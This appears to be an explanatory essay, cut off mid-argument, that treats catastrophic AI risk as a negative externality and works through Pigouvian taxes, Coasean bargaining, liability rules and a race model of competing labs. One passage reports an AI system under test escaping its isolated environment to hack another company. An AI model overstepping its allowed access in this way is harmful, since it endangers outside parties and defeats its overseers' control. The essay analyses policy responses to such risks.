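# AI existential risk as a negative externality: taxes, liability and bargaining for frontier AI development

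## Externalities, corrective taxes and bargaining: the basic ideas

An externality is a cost or benefit that an activity places on people who are not party to the decision and that no price reflects. Pollution is the standard case. A factory's customers pay for its goods and its owner pays for labour and fuel, but nobody pays for the smoke. Welfare economics, which asks whether private choices add up to a good result for everyone, offers two main kinds of remedy. One goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) and makes the polluter pay. The other goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) and relies on bargaining between the parties once the law has settled their rights.

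Economists have recently applied the idea to artificial intelligence. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list catastrophic risk among the costs that AI may impose on outsiders, along with higher electricity prices and lost jobs. The worry is that firms building the most capable systems keep much of the gain from moving fast but would bear only a small part of the loss if this caused a global catastrophe.

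An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. A frontier developer, or "lab", is a firm that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The term excludes companies that only build products on another firm's model. People disagree deeply about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The economic tools work the same way whatever the probability, but the size of any tax or damages award would depend on it.

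### A factory and a laundry

A hypothetical factory sells its product for $120 a tonne. The qth tonne made each week costs the owner 20 + q dollars, so each tonne costs $1 more than the one before. This is the private cost, the part the owner pays. He increases output while the next tonne sells for more than it costs him, and stops at 100 tonnes a week, where price and cost are both $120.

The smoke dirties the sheets of a laundry next door. An extra tonne does more damage when the air is already thick, and at an output of q tonnes a week, one more tonne costs the laundry q/4 dollars. The harm to others from one more unit of an activity is called the marginal external cost. Social cost is the sum of private and external cost, which here is 20 + 1.25q dollars for the next tonne. At 100 tonnes a week, the last tonne costs society $145 but is worth only $120 to the buyer. Output is best when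 the social cost of another tonne equals the price, so 20 + 1.25q = 120 and q = 80.

| Tonnes a week | Factory's profit | Laundry's loss | Profit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 60 | $4,200 | $450 | $3,750 |
| 80 | $4,800 | $800 | $4,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,750 |

The factory still emits some smoke at the best output. Starting from 100 tonnes, a complete ban would save the laundry $1,250 a week and cost the factory $5,000. In this example, limiting the factory to 60 tonnes would be just as wasteful as having no limit.

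A tax of $20 a tonne leads the owner to cut production from 100 tonnes to 80, because the next tonne now costs him 40 + q dollars, which reaches $120 at 80 tonnes. In general, a Pigouvian tax equals the marginal external cost at the socially best level of the activity, which here is $20 a tonne. An inspector who measured the harm at the factory's present output of 100 tonnes would find $25 a tonne. A tax at that rate would cut production to 75 tonnes, losing five tonnes that were worth more than their full cost, including the harm from smoke.

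### Pigou's case for the tax

Pigou put the argument in terms of what an extra unit of investment yields. Its private net product is the part that comes back to the investor, and its social net product is the yield to everybody. Investors look only to the first, so where the two differ, they put too much money into some uses and too little into others. Factory smoke costs a large town dearly in damaged buildings, laundry bills and extra lamps, and none of this appears in the factory's accounts. By contrast, investors put too little into lighthouses, which guide ships that pay no toll, and into scientific research, which often benefits people who never paid for it.

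A new technology does not impose an externality merely by ruining its competitors. When an electric lighting company takes customers from a gas works, the owners of the gas works lose money. Pigou argued that buyers gain as much from the lower price as the old producers lose, so private and social product are equal and there is no reason for a corrective charge.

Where the gap was real, Pigou proposed taxing activities that do harm they are not charged for and giving a bounty, or subsidy, to those that do good they are not paid for. He cited the special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which paid for the roads that cars wore out. Where many people's choices affect one another in very complicated ways, as with building in a town, he thought taxes were not enough and wanted a public authority with direct powers of control. He was less exact about the tax rate, and Coase later complained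 about the lack of detail. According to Coase, the precise version, in which the tax equals the damage, was largely an oral tradition that economists passed on to their students.

Such a tax is meant to change behaviour. In the example it raises $1,600 a week, twice the laundry's remaining loss, because every tonne is taxed at the rate for the most harmful one. None of that money needs to reach the laundry. The polluter cuts back because the 81st tonne is no longer profitable, wherever the treasury sends the proceeds. Paying the laundry in proportion to its damage could even make things worse, if its owner then stayed in a spot she could have left at little cost. Faivre and Cen accordingly distinguish correction from redistributing gains and losses and from funding public oversight, which a tax on AI might also do. These aims can conflict, because a corrective tax that stopped the harmful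 activity altogether would raise no revenue.

### Coase's reply

Coase thought economists misdescribed the problem by asking how to restrain A from harming B. Restraining A harms A, so the choice is which harm to allow, and Coase wanted to avoid the more serious one. He used an English case in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor. The confectioner had used one of his mortars for more than sixty years, but the nuisance began only when the doctor built a consulting room at the end of his garden. The conflict therefore resulted from both the confectioner's noise and the doctor's decision to build there.

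He then pointed out that people can trade rights. Suppose the law allows the factory to emit smoke. The factory starts at an output of 100 tonnes, and the laundry's owner can offer to pay it to produce less. Cutting output to 80 tonnes would save her $450 a week and cost the factory $200 in profit, so any weekly payment between $200 and $450 leaves both better off. They will not agree to cut output further, because below 80 tonnes each tonne given up costs the factory more than it saves the laundry.

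Suppose instead that the laundry has a right to clean air. Output now starts at zero, and the factory's owner must buy permission to produce. Eighty tonnes a week are worth $4,800 to him and cost the laundry's owner $800, so both would gain from any price in between. He won't pay for an 81st tonne, because it would earn him less than $20 and cost her more than $20. Production therefore settles at 80 tonnes whoever holds the right, but the assignment of the right determines who pays whom, which here makes a difference of thousands of dollars a week.

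Coase applied the same logic to a cattle-raiser whose third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crop. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If it does not, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to give up the steer, and turning that money down costs him the same $3. The general claim, known as the Coase theorem, is that when rights are clear and bargaining is costless, the parties reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start.

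The efficient amount of pollution can depend on who starts with the right. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that the right is itself a form of wealth, and that richer people may pay more for quiet or clean air. This makes no difference when both parties are businesses concerned only with profit. But when smoke threatens a person's health or home, giving the right to her could lead to a different amount of smoke than giving it to the polluter, with each amount efficient given who owned what.

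Coase also argued against the tax itself with an example. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a device to prevent it costs $90, and the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. A $100 tax leads the factory to install the device, so society spends $90 on a problem it could have solved for $40. A better-designed tax would reflect the cheapest solution overall, but Coase could not imagine how a government would collect the data for it. This is a good objection, but it loses most of its force when victims have no cheap way to protect themselves.

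### When bargaining is costly

Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic", though readers often think he believed private bargains would take care of pollution. Someone has to find the other parties, negotiate with them, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Economists now call the costs of doing this transaction costs, and when they exceed the gain from a deal, the deal does not happen. Rights then tend to stay where the law first assigned them, whether or not that assignment was a good one.

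The misreading arose because economists were drawn to the first four sections of the 1960 article, according to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, a later commentary. Those sections, which include the part where bargaining is free, fill only seven and a half of the article's forty-four pages. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) credited the economist George Stigler with the theorem's name and formulation and called it a "stepping stone" towards studying economies where transactions cost something. In such economies, he said, taxes or regulation might do better than private negotiation, and the way to find out was to look at what real governments do. He had said much the same in 1960, when he argued that regulation was particularly likely to help where many people suffer, as with smoke, but that officials are fallible, enforcement is expensive,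 and sometimes the cheapest course is to leave the harm alone.

The number of people harmed matters because cleaner air is a public good. Suppose the factory's smoke falls on 450 households instead of one laundry, with the same total damage. Cutting output from 100 tonnes to 80 would be worth $1 a week to each household, and the factory would agree for a little over 44 cents from each. But cleaner air is non-rival, since one household's breathing leaves no less for the next, and non-excludable, since nobody can keep it from a household that did not pay. So each household does best by free-riding, which means enjoying the cleaner air while the others pay for it.

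The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives a two-person example. Bob and Sally would each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they share the cost equally, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so they get no station although both wanted one.

If the 450 households have a right to clean air, nobody needs to collect money from them, but the factory needs all 450 to sign. Each household can therefore hold out for a large share of the gain, and if enough of them do, their demands add up to more than the factory can pay. With a risk of extinction, every living person is in the position of these households.

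### Three ways to protect a right

Calabresi and Melamed added to the ideas of Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain by distinguishing three ways the law can protect an entitlement. The law has to decide both who holds the entitlement, meaning whose interest prevails when two conflict, and which kind of protection the holder gets.

Under a property rule, nobody may take the entitlement without buying it at a price the holder accepts. A laundry owner with this protection can get a court order to stop the smoke, so the factory's owner needs her agreement to keep emitting it. Under a liability rule, the factory may emit smoke without her consent if it pays an amount set by a court or other public body. If that amount equals the harm done, the factory's owner again chooses 80 tonnes. He pays $800 a week in damages, half of what he would pay under the tax, and the money goes to the laundry owner. An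 inalienability rule forbids selling the entitlement, even when both sides are willing. In most places, for example, the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery.

The case for liability rules rests on the holdouts and free riders that defeat bargaining. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels, each worth $8,000 to its owner. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each to turn it into a park. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, yet under a property rule the sale may fail because owners hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus and citizens understate what the park is worth to them, hoping that others will pay. A government can get the park built by setting the price of the land and taxing the citizens for the benefit. Accident law rests on the same reasoning, since a driver cannot negotiate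 in advance with everyone he might run over.

A weakness of liability rules is that the official price may be wrong. Suppose an owner says her parcel is worth $12,000 to her, when her neighbours sold theirs for $10,000. She may be bluffing or she may love the place, and a court has no good way to tell, so she can lose the parcel at a price she would never have accepted.

Calabresi and Melamed give several justifications for inalienability, including protecting people from their own choices. Two others concern harm to third parties. First, if selling land to a polluter would injure so many neighbours that no buyer could afford the proper charge, a ban saves the effort of calculating it. Second, some harms to outsiders have no measure that people would accept as objective. A liability rule needs a figure, so Calabresi and Melamed thought the state could only ignore such harms or forbid the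 transactions that cause them.

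## Why catastrophic AI risk counts as an externality, and where the fit is poor

Applying the idea of an externality to a frontier developer requires identifying which activity creates the danger, who gains from that activity, who could be harmed, and how much of the loss the developer would bear.

### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

An AI model can harm outsiders during training, while its developer uses it internally for testing and research, or after its release to customers. In July 2026 an AI system that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. One of the two models in the test was not yet on sale.

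*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of competing labs that separates the hazard of training from the hazard of use. Hazard is the rate, usually per month, at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not yet occurred. Step hazard comes from training, and each gain in capability adds some because nobody can be sure in advance how the stronger model will behave. State hazard comes from use, and it grows with every month that people keep running a model, even if its capability stays the same. A pause in training stops step hazard, but state hazard continues for as long as people run the existing models. A hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

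The gains from frontier AI go to the developer's shareholders and staff, and to customers who get more from the product than they pay for it. The risk of extinction falls on everyone alive, including customers, but customers put less pressure on a developer to reduce that risk than passengers put on an airline to fly safely. A passenger who thinks an airline is unsafe can refuse to fly. This makes her safer and loses the airline a fare, so the airline has a reason to maintain its planes. Someone who cancels her chatbot subscription for fear of extinction is no safer, because she would die whether or not she was a customer. Even a well-informed customer therefore has little reason to pay more for a safer developer's product.

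People in other countries usually have no vote in the state that regulates the developer. People not yet born can't buy, vote or sue, and extinction would mean they never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that would harm them, so the headcounts below exclude them.

An example with invented figures shows how much of the risk can fall on people outside the firm. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion, with 5,000 staff, plans a training run that adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction. These figures are not an estimate of any real run's risk. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the run causes 820,000 expected deaths (the number who would die multiplied by the probability). Only half an expected death is among the firm's staff, and the shareholders' expected loss is $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the firm's value.

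### Why the developers' own lives are not enough

If AI killed everyone, the people who built it would die too, so they may seem to have every reason to be careful already. Matthew Barnett, who posts as MatthewJBar, made this point in reply to a writer who suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not need to worry because he was having a bunker built. Barnett doubted that a bunker would help, and argued that even if it did, Altman would come out to find the economy ruined and many people he knew dead. He thought it made no sense to claim both that everyone loses the AI race and that Altman is racing out of selfishness.

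Barnett is right that greed can't explain a race to near-certain death. But a developer can share fully in the catastrophe and still bear almost none of its cost. In the example, the firm's staff make up about one in 1.6 million of the people who would die. That proportion is the same at any level of risk, as the same invented firm shows under three different assumptions:

| Chance of extinction added by the run | Expected deaths worldwide | Expected deaths among staff | Expected loss to shareholders |
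|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 0.005 | $1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 0.5 | $100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | 50 | $10 billion |

Suppose a successful run would add $10 billion to the firm's value. Shareholders who cared only about money would approve it at any risk below about 1 in 100, although a risk of 1 in 100 means 82 million expected deaths. Executives who also valued their own lives would accept less risk. How much less depends on how they feel about a small chance of death, which people do accept for money and for fun. Self-interest therefore rules out the most reckless runs but leaves a wide range of risk levels at which the developer gains and the rest of the world, on average, loses heavily.

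In Gan's model, a catastrophe destroys every lab's stake. The labs still develop faster than they would under a common rule, partly because each considers only its own share of the danger it creates for the group. Even the common rule serves only the labs' joint interest, because Gan leaves out losses to outsiders.

Developers may care about other people. The externality argument assumes only that, like most people, they give a stranger's life less weight than their own. An executive who weighted the two equally would count all 820,000 expected deaths, and a tax would have nothing to correct.

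### Weak incentives and sincere beliefs

A firm might also take too much risk because it thinks the risk is small. Suppose two developers are each planning the example run. One accepts that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and goes ahead because nearly all of the loss would fall on others. The other believes the chance is 1 in 100 million and would go ahead even if it had to bear the whole loss itself. Only the first has an externality problem in the strict sense, because it knowingly imposes the risk on others. If the second is wrong, the problem is its mistaken belief about the risk, although an outsider would see the same run in both cases.

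Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, described something like this split when he resigned in September 2026. CBS News reported him saying that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, so ignorance of the danger can't explain why he works at a frontier lab.

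Weak incentives do not neatly explain Coxon's description of Anthropic. He said that its staff believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Someone who thinks this may sincerely expect her firm's work to lower the total risk, and so see it as a benefit to outsiders. Coxon is one former employee who had just left in protest, but there is broader evidence that some insiders want more caution than their firms will choose alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 staff at AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

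Researchers outside these firms also sincerely disagree about the risk. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction, or 10% on one wording of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) includes a comparison with 1,321 researchers' answers to such a question, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

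Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, while malicious use, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often. This is consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. But it suggests that a developer who rarely thinks about extinction is not unusual in the field.

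One test of whether a firm's incentives are at fault is whether it would change its plan if it had to bear the entire loss. If it would not, either it needs better evidence about the risk, for example from testing, or it is right and its critics are wrong. The choice of remedy also depends on the answer. The prospect of paying damages would do little to deter a developer that puts the risk at 1 in 100 million. A tax paid in advance would deter it whatever it believed, but only because the tax would be based on the government's estimate of the risk instead of the firm's, so it helps only if the government's estimate is better.

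In practice, a poor incentive can produce a sincere belief that a project's dangers are unlikely, because people whose wealth depends on the project have a reason to think so. Making the firm bear more of the loss might therefore improve its judgment as well as its choices, though this effect is too uncertain to rely on.

### How the risk differs from smoke

Some of AI's external costs are visible. Faivre and Cen cite an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities already meter the power those data centres use.

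Nobody can directly measure a chance of extinction. If the example run went ahead, no catastrophe would follow in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and an inspector could not tell afterwards whether the odds had been 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. Even a hundred safe runs would leave the inspector unsure, because if each had carried an independent 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe, there would still be a 37% chance that all hundred ended safely.

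The risk is hard to measure, but it is still a cost. People buy smoke alarms to reduce their chance of dying in a fire, and they don't consider the money wasted if the house never burns. A developer that raises everyone's chance of death takes away some of the safety they value, even if they all survive.

A government that taxes smoke can also raise the rate if the air is still too dirty after a year. If a government set the charge on the example run too low and the run caused human extinction, nobody would be left to revise the charge. The usual approach of starting with a rough figure and adjusting it is therefore much less safe here.

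Smaller accidents might give some warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Some participants expected such events to lead to protective rules before any event killed a tenth of humanity. That hope is reasonable, but regulators might learn little from a power grid failure about the odds of losing control of a much more capable system.

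Extinction risk also differs from the factory example in how the harm adds up. In that example, each extra tonne did more damage than the one before. An added extinction risk does less expected damage when the existing risk is higher, because it makes a difference only if humanity would otherwise have survived. Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that other developers' plans already carried a 50% chance of extinction. The example run's expected toll would then fall by half, from 820,000 to 410,000. A charge equal to the marginal external cost would therefore shrink as the world became more dangerous. This hardly matters when the existing risk is small, but someone who thinks it is large should be wary of pricing each run separately.

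### Leaders and followers

The order in which firms develop AI models could matter a great deal to the risk they create. This differs from carbon emissions, where a thousand similar cars emit about a thousand times as much as one and it makes little difference which started first. The first developer to reach a new AI capability creates a system whose behaviour nobody has seen. A second firm that trains a similar model a year later repeats a step the world has already survived, and it may learn from what went wrong.

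If nine-tenths of the risk in the example run came from being first, a follower that carried out an identical run would add 82,000 expected deaths, compared with the leader's 820,000. A charge per model or per unit of computing would be the same for both firms, so it would be too low for the leader, too high for the follower, or both. An accurate charge would have to depend on how far a model goes beyond what already exists, which is harder to measure than electricity or chips.

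Followers still add some risk. Each additional system in use can fail or be obtained by someone who would misuse it, and a follower may have weaker security than the leader. A follower may also be close enough behind to make the leader hurry. In Gan's terms, the leader creates most of the step hazard, while everyone who runs a dangerous model contributes to state hazard.

Economists have no settled way to model how the number of labs affects total risk. In the main version of Gan's model, total hazard at a given research speed is the same however many labs there are. An alternative version gives each lab a fixed hazard, so going from three labs to four at the same speed raises the total by a third. Gan adopted the main version to isolate the effects of competition and does not offer it as an estimate of the physical risk from an extra lab.

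The risk may not grow evenly with capability either. Gan models labs' progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the risk comes in the last three months. If the real pattern is similar, a charge based on average risk would be too high for most of the period and far too low at the end.

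### Benefits that developers do not keep

Developers also create benefits they are not paid for. Pigou observed that investors put too little into research because others share the results, and others' share appears to be large. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in American business after the Second World War kept about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. They captured about 7% in the first year, and their extra profits then eroded by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors copied or improved on the original.

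An economist writing for Econlib (2004) could not follow how Nordhaus had reached the exact figure and doubted that it should be treated as settled. The figure is also an average across innovations that differ widely. Drug companies with strong patents may keep a large share of the gain, while better weather forecasts earn their inventors almost nothing. Later research summarised by ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, uses a different measure and finds that each dollar invested in innovation returns at least $4 in social benefits, and perhaps as much as $20. Both results imply that firms left to themselves innovate too little.

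Frontier AI developers might keep a larger share of the gains than the average innovator, since only a few firms can produce the technology. But Nordhaus found signs that computer and software firms kept an even smaller share than others, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. If developers keep anything close to 2.2% of the gains, the benefit to everyone else could be enormous. The net externality, the sum of all effects on outsiders, could then be positive even if the risk of extinction is real.

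We can compare the two sides without putting a dollar value on lives. About 60 million people die each year. If the example run sped up medical research enough to prevent 820,000 deaths, a little over 1% of one year's total, it would save as many lives as it would take in expectation. Any other gains, such as cheaper goods or new science, would be additional. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine will find it easy to believe that the run could prevent that many deaths.

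But the same treatments might arrive two years later from a safer run, in which case the benefit of the risky run is only the lives saved in those two years. Besides killing everyone alive, extinction would destroy every benefit still to come. Anyone who thinks future generations count will consider it far worse than 8.2 billion separate deaths, and for them 820,000 prevented deaths would not come close to offsetting the risk.

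Sceptics reject the comparison because they doubt that any such risk exists. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) accepts that some AI systems can now propose and test changes to themselves, including changes that make them better at further changes. He denies that these results by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence, which many extinction scenarios require. If the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, the remaining effects on others are ordinary costs, such as higher electricity bills, and benefits that developers mostly don't capture. In that case, a subsidy may well be easier to justify than a tax.

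Frontier AI development has a negative net externality only if the risk is more than negligible, a slower or more careful path would still deliver most of the benefits, and going slower reduces the danger. The last condition may not hold. In Gan's model, delay helps because safety researchers use the extra months to learn. Without that learning, delay only means spending longer with dangerous systems at each level of capability, which increases the risk. Forecasts collected by the Forecasting Research Institute fit the more common view that speed is dangerous. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

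Even a positive total would not mean that developers take enough care. Suppose a precaution costing $60 million would halve the risk of the example run, preventing 410,000 expected deaths and saving the shareholders an expected $50 million. A firm that acted only for its shareholders would reject it, even if the run as a whole did the world far more good than harm.

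## How competition between developers adds to the risk

Even without competitors, a developer would leave most of the world's losses from a catastrophe out of its plans. Competition gives developers a further reason to hurry, because a firm that slows down may lose the market to one that does not. It also adds rival firms to the victims, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy them too.

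### Losses to rivals and losses to the public

Suppose the firm planning the example run has two rivals, each also worth $1 trillion. The run's 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction costs each firm's shareholders $100 million in expectation. The firm planning the run counts its own $100 million and ignores its rivals' expected loss of $200 million. If the three firms decided together, they would count all $300 million.

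That would be a better decision for the firms, but it would hardly help the public. The run still causes 820,000 expected deaths. A firm deciding alone counts a loss of about $120 for each expected death, and three firms deciding together count about $370. An agreement between developers could therefore fully account for the harm they do to one another and still ignore nearly all the harm to everyone else.

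Most economic models of the AI race measure only the harm developers do to one another. The modelling began with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which each developer makes a single choice and sacrifices safety to try to finish first. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can adjust their speed from moment to moment, but a disaster matters to them only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also took some account of society's losses.

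Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a two-player race with the choice of a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who wants the best total result. The planner's total includes only the two players' losses. It might cover a great many people if the players are the United States and China, whose rivalry Tan mainly has in mind, but it leaves out almost everyone if they are two firms. The conclusion in these papers that competition makes development too fast therefore usually means too fast for the competitors themselves.

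### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan works out how much too fast that might be. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The race lasts through what Gan calls the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab wants to maximise

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

The first term is the chance of survival. H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of every lab's monthly hazards over the whole period, because a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff. The second term discounts the payoff for delay, where T is the number of months the lab takes to finish and r is its monthly discount rate. The last term is the lab's expected payoff if there is no catastrophe. It equals the value of the lab's business, B, plus the prize for commercial leadership, Π, multiplied by the probability p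 of winning it.

More research makes the lab finish sooner. This raises the timing term and improves the lab's odds of winning the prize, but it lowers the chance of survival because safety researchers have less time to learn before labs reach dangerous capabilities. Gan measures this effect on survival by the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, H. A value of 1% a month means an extra month lowers H by 0.01. In Gan's main example, the value of a month is high when labs are moving fast and low when they are already slow.

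A lab keeps speeding up until the value of a month is high enough to outweigh what it gains from saving one. Gan calls this level the hurdle. It depends on who is deciding and what they stand to gain:

- Suppose a common rule sets the same speed for all three labs. No lab can get ahead, so a month saved is worth only the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. The labs together bear all the added hazard to their businesses. They therefore accept a month of delay whenever it cuts the hazard by at least 0.25%. The hurdle is r.
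- Now let each lab choose its own speed, but award the prize by lottery. A month saved is still worth 0.25%. A lab that speeds up alone adds only a third as much hazard as all three would together, so it sets its 0.25% gain against a third of the value of a month. The hurdle triples to 0.75%, or Nr, where N is the number of labs.
- Finally, let a head start improve the odds of winning. Being a month ahead of two level rivals raises a lab's chance from 33% to about 35%. Gan makes the prize worth three times B, so this adds about 2.5% to the lab's payoff. The total gain from a month saved is now 2.75%, and three times that is roughly 8.3%.

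In general, the racing hurdle is Nr + κ(N−1)π, where κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake (one half in this example).

| Who decides, and how the prize is awarded | Hurdle, % a month | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
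| Separate labs, prize by lottery | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Separate labs, head start helps | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Even the 6% risk is the level that suits the labs. If the catastrophe were human extinction, it would mean about 490 million expected deaths. The labs stop slowing down when another month would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, because they would lose more than they gained by waiting longer. But that month would prevent about 19 million expected deaths. About 5 million people die in an ordinary month, so on these figures waiting would save lives even if the finished AI ended all deaths.

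These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on capability research, then chose the value of κ that made them do so. The contest's large role in the 8.3% hurdle therefore mostly results from the set-up. The exercise does show that impatience and the shared hazard could not explain such a fast race by themselves, because together they account for only 0.75% of the 8.3%.

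### How much of the gap is the contest's fault?

Racing labs differ from labs under a common rule in that they compete for a prize and each ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals. How much of the extra risk we attribute to the competition for the prize depends on which of these two differences we imagine removing first.

Removing the contest between labs first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total fall to 6%. If each lab instead first counts in full the hazard its own research adds, while still competing for the prize, the chance drops to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total fall. Gan reports both shares and their average, 65%.

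The answers differ so much because the effects of the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the risk will accept three times as much of it for any given gain, including a better chance of winning the prize. Quoting only one figure would make the contest look like either nearly the whole problem (91%) or a secondary one (39%).

The contest also matters less when the danger is smaller. When Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest now accounts for 69% of the difference if it is done first and 20% if it is done second, an average of 44%.

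If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose a speed of 50%. At a risk of 5%, the median answer in the large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, a month of delay at that speed is worth 0.31%. That is below the 0.75% hurdle, so even without a contest, labs would go faster than Gan assumed. It is barely above the 0.25% hurdle for a common rule, so the labs' own interests would provide only a weak case for slowing down. Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher than a survey answer about AI in general. But someone who accepts the survey median would have to base most of the case for restraint on the public's losses, which the model leaves out.

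### When one lab slows down

If one lab in Gan's main example adopts the common-rule speed by itself, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the same rule would bring if it applied to all three labs. A milder pledge by one lab achieves only a slightly larger share of the possible improvement, about 30%. When one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if every lab made the same cut.

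When one lab slows down, its rivals may speed up. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times B, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times B, so a small slowdown has no effect on rivals, but a large one does.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about leading by example. In their model, firms divide limited resources between safety and speed in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them may end up better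 off. This depends on the commitment being convincing. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all the labs to keep to the common speed would break down, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Competitive pressure may explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while spending billions to develop AI faster. A rule that binds every firm lets each one be more careful without falling behind. Executives could want such a rule for entirely selfish reasons, but they would then want it to be only as strict as their own interests require.

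When labs are racing, requiring more safety research leads them to go faster, which cancels part of the benefit. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same amount of safety research under a common rule, the chance would be 4%. Faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from making safety research more productive.

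A common rule can also be too weak to reduce the risk much. In Gan's example, a rule that can delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months can lower the chance of catastrophe only to 47% at best.

Gan finds that labs would move at the speed a common rule would set, even without the rule, if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so they would no longer compete for the lead. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, speeding up the danger and the payoff in the same proportion. When deciding whether to do more research, each lab would therefore face the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

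This result contradicts the view, which people often hold, that open publication speeds AI up, and it holds only when publication is complete and immediate. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to do more of that research. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. Gan also interprets the danger as AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, so the calculation leaves out criminals or armies misusing what the labs publish.

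### When the size of the loss cancels out

In Gan's model, greater danger gives labs a reason to slow down, although they ignore much of that danger. Tan argues that labs have no such reason in some races, even when the danger is greater.

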